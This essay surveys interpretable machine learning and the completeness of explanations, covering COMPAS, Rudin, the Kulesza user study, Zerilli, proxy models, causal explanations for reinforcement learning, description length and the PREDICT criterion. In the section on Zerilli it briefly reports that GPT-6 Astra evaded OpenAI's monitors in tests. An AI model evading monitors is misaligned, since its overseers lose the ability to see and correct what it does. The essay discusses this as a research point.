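Interpretability and completeness conflict only if the model is complicated. Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models have to be complicated, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She criticises a graph from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The graph isn't based on data, and its axes have no units.

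The rule list that predicts arrests from only age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model was no more accurate than a public one, and is weaker evidence about whether complicated models are more accurate than interpretable ones. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

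She took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After the team reprocessed the data, the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful features.

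Readable models can take a lot of computation to build. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the rule list, minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The objective resembles LIME's, but here the short model makes the predictions itself instead of imitating another model. λ still determines how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list, though Rudin claims that on data of this kind the loss is often close to zero.

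Complexity can also reduce accuracy in practice. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each entry, the chance of at least one error across 130 of COMPAS's factors is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model with three factors, it is about 3%. According to Rudin, typing errors in COMPAS scores have sometimes determined bail decisions.

Her argument is less persuasive for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major improvements in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Such a model may be easier to explain than an ordinary network, but a person still couldn't work through its arithmetic. For open-ended language tasks, nobody has a rule list that can compete with a large language model. But a lender that uses a language model to score loan applications can't justify that choice on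 these grounds, because readable models for credit scoring already exist.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of the ban that requires companies to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and concludes that they would then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions.

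### How much detail people can use

The other premise is that people can follow only short explanations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how much detail helps. They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to the songs it recommended, read explanations on paper and said why they thought it had chosen each song.

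The researchers separately varied the explanation's soundness (how truthful each part was) and its completeness (how much of the system it described). Gilpin and colleagues' definition of completeness combines the two.

| Soundness / completeness | Reason for each song | Other information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, certainty, overview of the process | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
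| Medium / medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High / low | Sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Scores among the worst |
| Low / high | A single question that imitates the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, certainty, overview of the process | Second-highest average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people understood the system best when explanations gave the most detail. The researchers had expected the fullest and most truthful explanations to overload people, and the medium ones to be the best compromise. The two groups with the fullest explanations were also the most positive about whether reading them was worth the effort.

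The groups had only four or five people each, so these results are suggestive at best. The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones, which may have favoured people who had more to talk about. Even the fullest explanations showed only a few of the 100 trees. The results suggest people can use more detail than designers tend to give them, but none of the explanations came close to a complete description of a large network.

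People also didn't always absorb what they read. Every participant had a full list of the song features the recommender could use, but each at some point assumed it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the list several times before asking whether the recommender used lyrics.

### The standard people apply to one another

Complete explanations may also be unnecessary. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that votes to ban tall buildings. The council could scan its members' brains to document how each reached a decision, but naming the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as protecting local recreational facilities, would be more useful. People accept reasons like these from officials and judges, even though nobody can trace them to the brain processes behind the decision. Zerilli argues that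 a machine that takes over such a job should normally be held to the same standard.

He thinks a brief explanation that lets people predict the system's outputs is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. The explanation should describe the system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predictions based on it should be at least as accurate as those based on the reasons people give for their own decisions. It doesn't have to match the system's internal process. For example, a prisoner might learn that a risk tool associated crime with their Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing. They could challenge the score on that basis without seeing the model's weights.

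A brief explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works, as Rudin's account of a dispute over COMPAS illustrates. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation that cited race could therefore predict the scores well, but a prisoner who relied on it might challenge a calculation that COMPAS never made.

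Zerilli also assumes that machine learning systems aren't sophisticated enough to deceive people. That assumption was reasonable for the supervised models he discusses, but it is no longer safe for every system, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. Zerilli allows that features of a particular system can outweigh his presumption of equal treatment, and a capacity to mislead may well be one of them.

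### When a simplification misleads

A short explanation can be harmful even when nobody intends to deceive. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare proxy models to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for much everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts know these limits and can work within them. An applicant who receives a proxy model of a lender's network usually doesn't know where the proxy fails, and may rely on it in those cases.

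Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between a proxy's simplicity, its accuracy and the range of cases it covers. If the lender stops awarding points for employment after four years, the original formula is still simple, and it is still exact for people with up to four years of employment, but not for those with more. Adding "years after the fourth don't count" makes it accurate again but a few words longer. A proxy for a large network may need thousands of such exceptions, most of which may be unknown.

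To trust a proxy, people need to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its accuracy is uncertain. Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to win users' trust with a simple account of a complicated system when those users can't understand where the account falls short. They consider it worse to optimise the account to hide the system's undesirable features.

Some simplification is still acceptable. The lender could give applicants the original formula and explain that it holds only for up to four years in employment. It would be wrong to show the formula without that limit to reassure someone with nine years. If the lender doesn't know the limits of its explanation, it can still state which kinds of application it has checked.

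Warning people about an explanation's limits may not be enough, because they also infer things that the explanation doesn't contain. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues propose pairing explanations to compensate for such misunderstandings (*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, 2025). For example, a lender that favours people with two to four years in their job could tell an applicant that three years would be enough but six would not, so that the applicant doesn't assume a longer time would also be enough.

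Mittelstadt and colleagues want researchers to develop interactive methods that help people question and contest decisions. Such methods are relevant to Zerilli's comparison with human decision-makers. An official's short reason is acceptable partly because people can ask how it would apply to another case, and they can't do that with a fixed explanation from a machine.

### Keeping the ends of a causal chain

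If an explanation has to leave something out, a fixed rule could determine what to omit. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) propose such a rule for reinforcement learning agents, which use rewards to learn which actions to take. The researchers draw a graph of how actions affect the agent's environment. A complete explanation of an action is the whole causal chain from the action to the rewards it can lead to. A minimally complete explanation keeps the action's immediate result, the rewards and whatever directly produces them, and omits everything in between.

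Suppose an agent in an invented game is rewarded for winning battles, and it opens a mine. The mine produces ore, which is made into metal and then swords. The swords equip soldiers, who win battles. The minimally complete explanation is that the agent opened the mine to get ore, because its goal is to have soldiers and win battles. To answer "Why not build a farm?", the method compares the two actions' chains of effects and reports where they differ.

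Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people who watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". People who received the causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 8.5 for people with no explanation (p = 0.006) and 9.0 for people who were told only which variables an action was likely to increase (p = 0.034). Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

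These results support causal explanations but not the rule for shortening them. In the paper's StarCraft example, the chain has no intermediate steps to remove, so the minimal and complete explanations are the same. A more detailed causal graph produced an average score of 10.2, not significantly different from 10.9.

The explanations are also complete only relative to the researchers' graph, which describes the game rather than the agent's internal computation. The researchers tested whether the graph tracked the agent's behaviour by using it to predict the agent's actions. With simple linear equations, it predicted 94.7% of them in StarCraft II but only 56.9% in a simulated walking task, where the agent's actions vary continuously.

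### Measuring simplicity by description length

A more general approach measures an explanation's simplicity and its errors in the same unit. The minimum description length principle, from information theory, prefers the model with the smallest value of

length of the model + length of the data, given the model

where both lengths are in bits. The second term is the cost of correcting the model's mistakes. For example, "approve anyone with a guarantor" is a short description of the guarantor lender, but it needs a correction for applicants with no guarantor, a high income and low debt. The full rule is longer and needs no correction.

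Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this principle to explanations of neural networks. The explanation's length measures its complexity, and the length of the corrections measures how unfaithful it is. Minimising the total would allow a very short explanation to make up for its errors, so they look instead for the shortest explanation that satisfies

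d(what the part does, what the explanation implies it does) ≤ ε

for every part of the network, where d measures the difference and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. Calling a part "a mathematical function" is true, but nobody could reconstruct the part from that description, so it fails the test. Raising ε permits shorter and less accurate explanations, which produces a curve much like the one Gilpin and colleagues wanted.

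Gauderis and colleagues divide the complexity into representation complexity and interpretation complexity. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect. The second is how hard it is to relate those parts to concepts that people have. Dividing a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. If representation complexity falls from 100 bits to 60 while interpretation complexity rises from 20 to 50, the total falls from 120 to 110. If interpretation complexity rises to 70 instead, the total is 130, so the new division is worse even though it is more compact.

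Interpretation complexity is hard to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to networks they expect people to understand, such as those with few connections. Reducing representation complexity then also improves interpretability if that expectation is right, which only tests with people could show. They acknowledge that description length also does not account for the effort of interpreting a description. For example, "the last digit of the millionth prime number" is a short and exact description of a digit, but few readers could work out which one.

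The tolerance also applies to each part separately. Exact descriptions of all the parts would give the behaviour of the whole network, but small errors in the descriptions can grow as they pass through later parts. If each of four later parts doubles its input, an error of 1 in the first part becomes an error of 16 in the output. A small ε therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation predicts the network's output well.

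### A test for inherently explainable models

Rudin's proposed ban would require a way to determine which models count as interpretable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, offer a criterion that a regulator could check. An explanation must state what each part of the model does and how the parts combine, up to the whole model, with evidence for each claim. A model is inherently explainable if such an explanation exists, and explained once somebody has provided it.

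A regression with 10,000 features shows why explaining a model's parts isn't enough. Each weight is simple to describe, and so is the way they combine, since all 10,000 contributions are added together. But Merry and colleagues think this explanation would give most readers no useful understanding. It might work if the features formed meaningful groups, such as medications and laboratory results, but an arbitrary collection may have no such groups.

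They applied the criterion to PREDICT, which estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and is used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. Their explanation has 12 claims about individual factors, such as the claim that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. Four more claims describe how groups of factors combine, and a final one covers the whole model. So PREDICT is also an example of the fairly simple models that Rudin recommends for high-stakes use.

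Merry and colleagues conclude that dense neural networks are not inherently explainable. Even a small network with 336 connections has 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) subsets of connections, too many to search exhaustively for meaningful parts. But researchers have found circuits in much larger networks without an exhaustive search. Merry and colleagues' criterion is also sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in another way.

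The criterion depends largely on the audience. Evidence counts if the intended audience accepts the method behind it, and an explanation is simple enough if that audience understands it. Merry and colleagues wrote the PREDICT explanation for academics who work with predictive models, and they treat readers' acceptance of it as evidence that their framework works. They set no limit on how large an explainable model can be, and they don't address what resources explanations take to produce or how to judge whether one is useful. A patient deciding whether to take medication could find the PREDICT explanation useless, even though the model meets the criterion.
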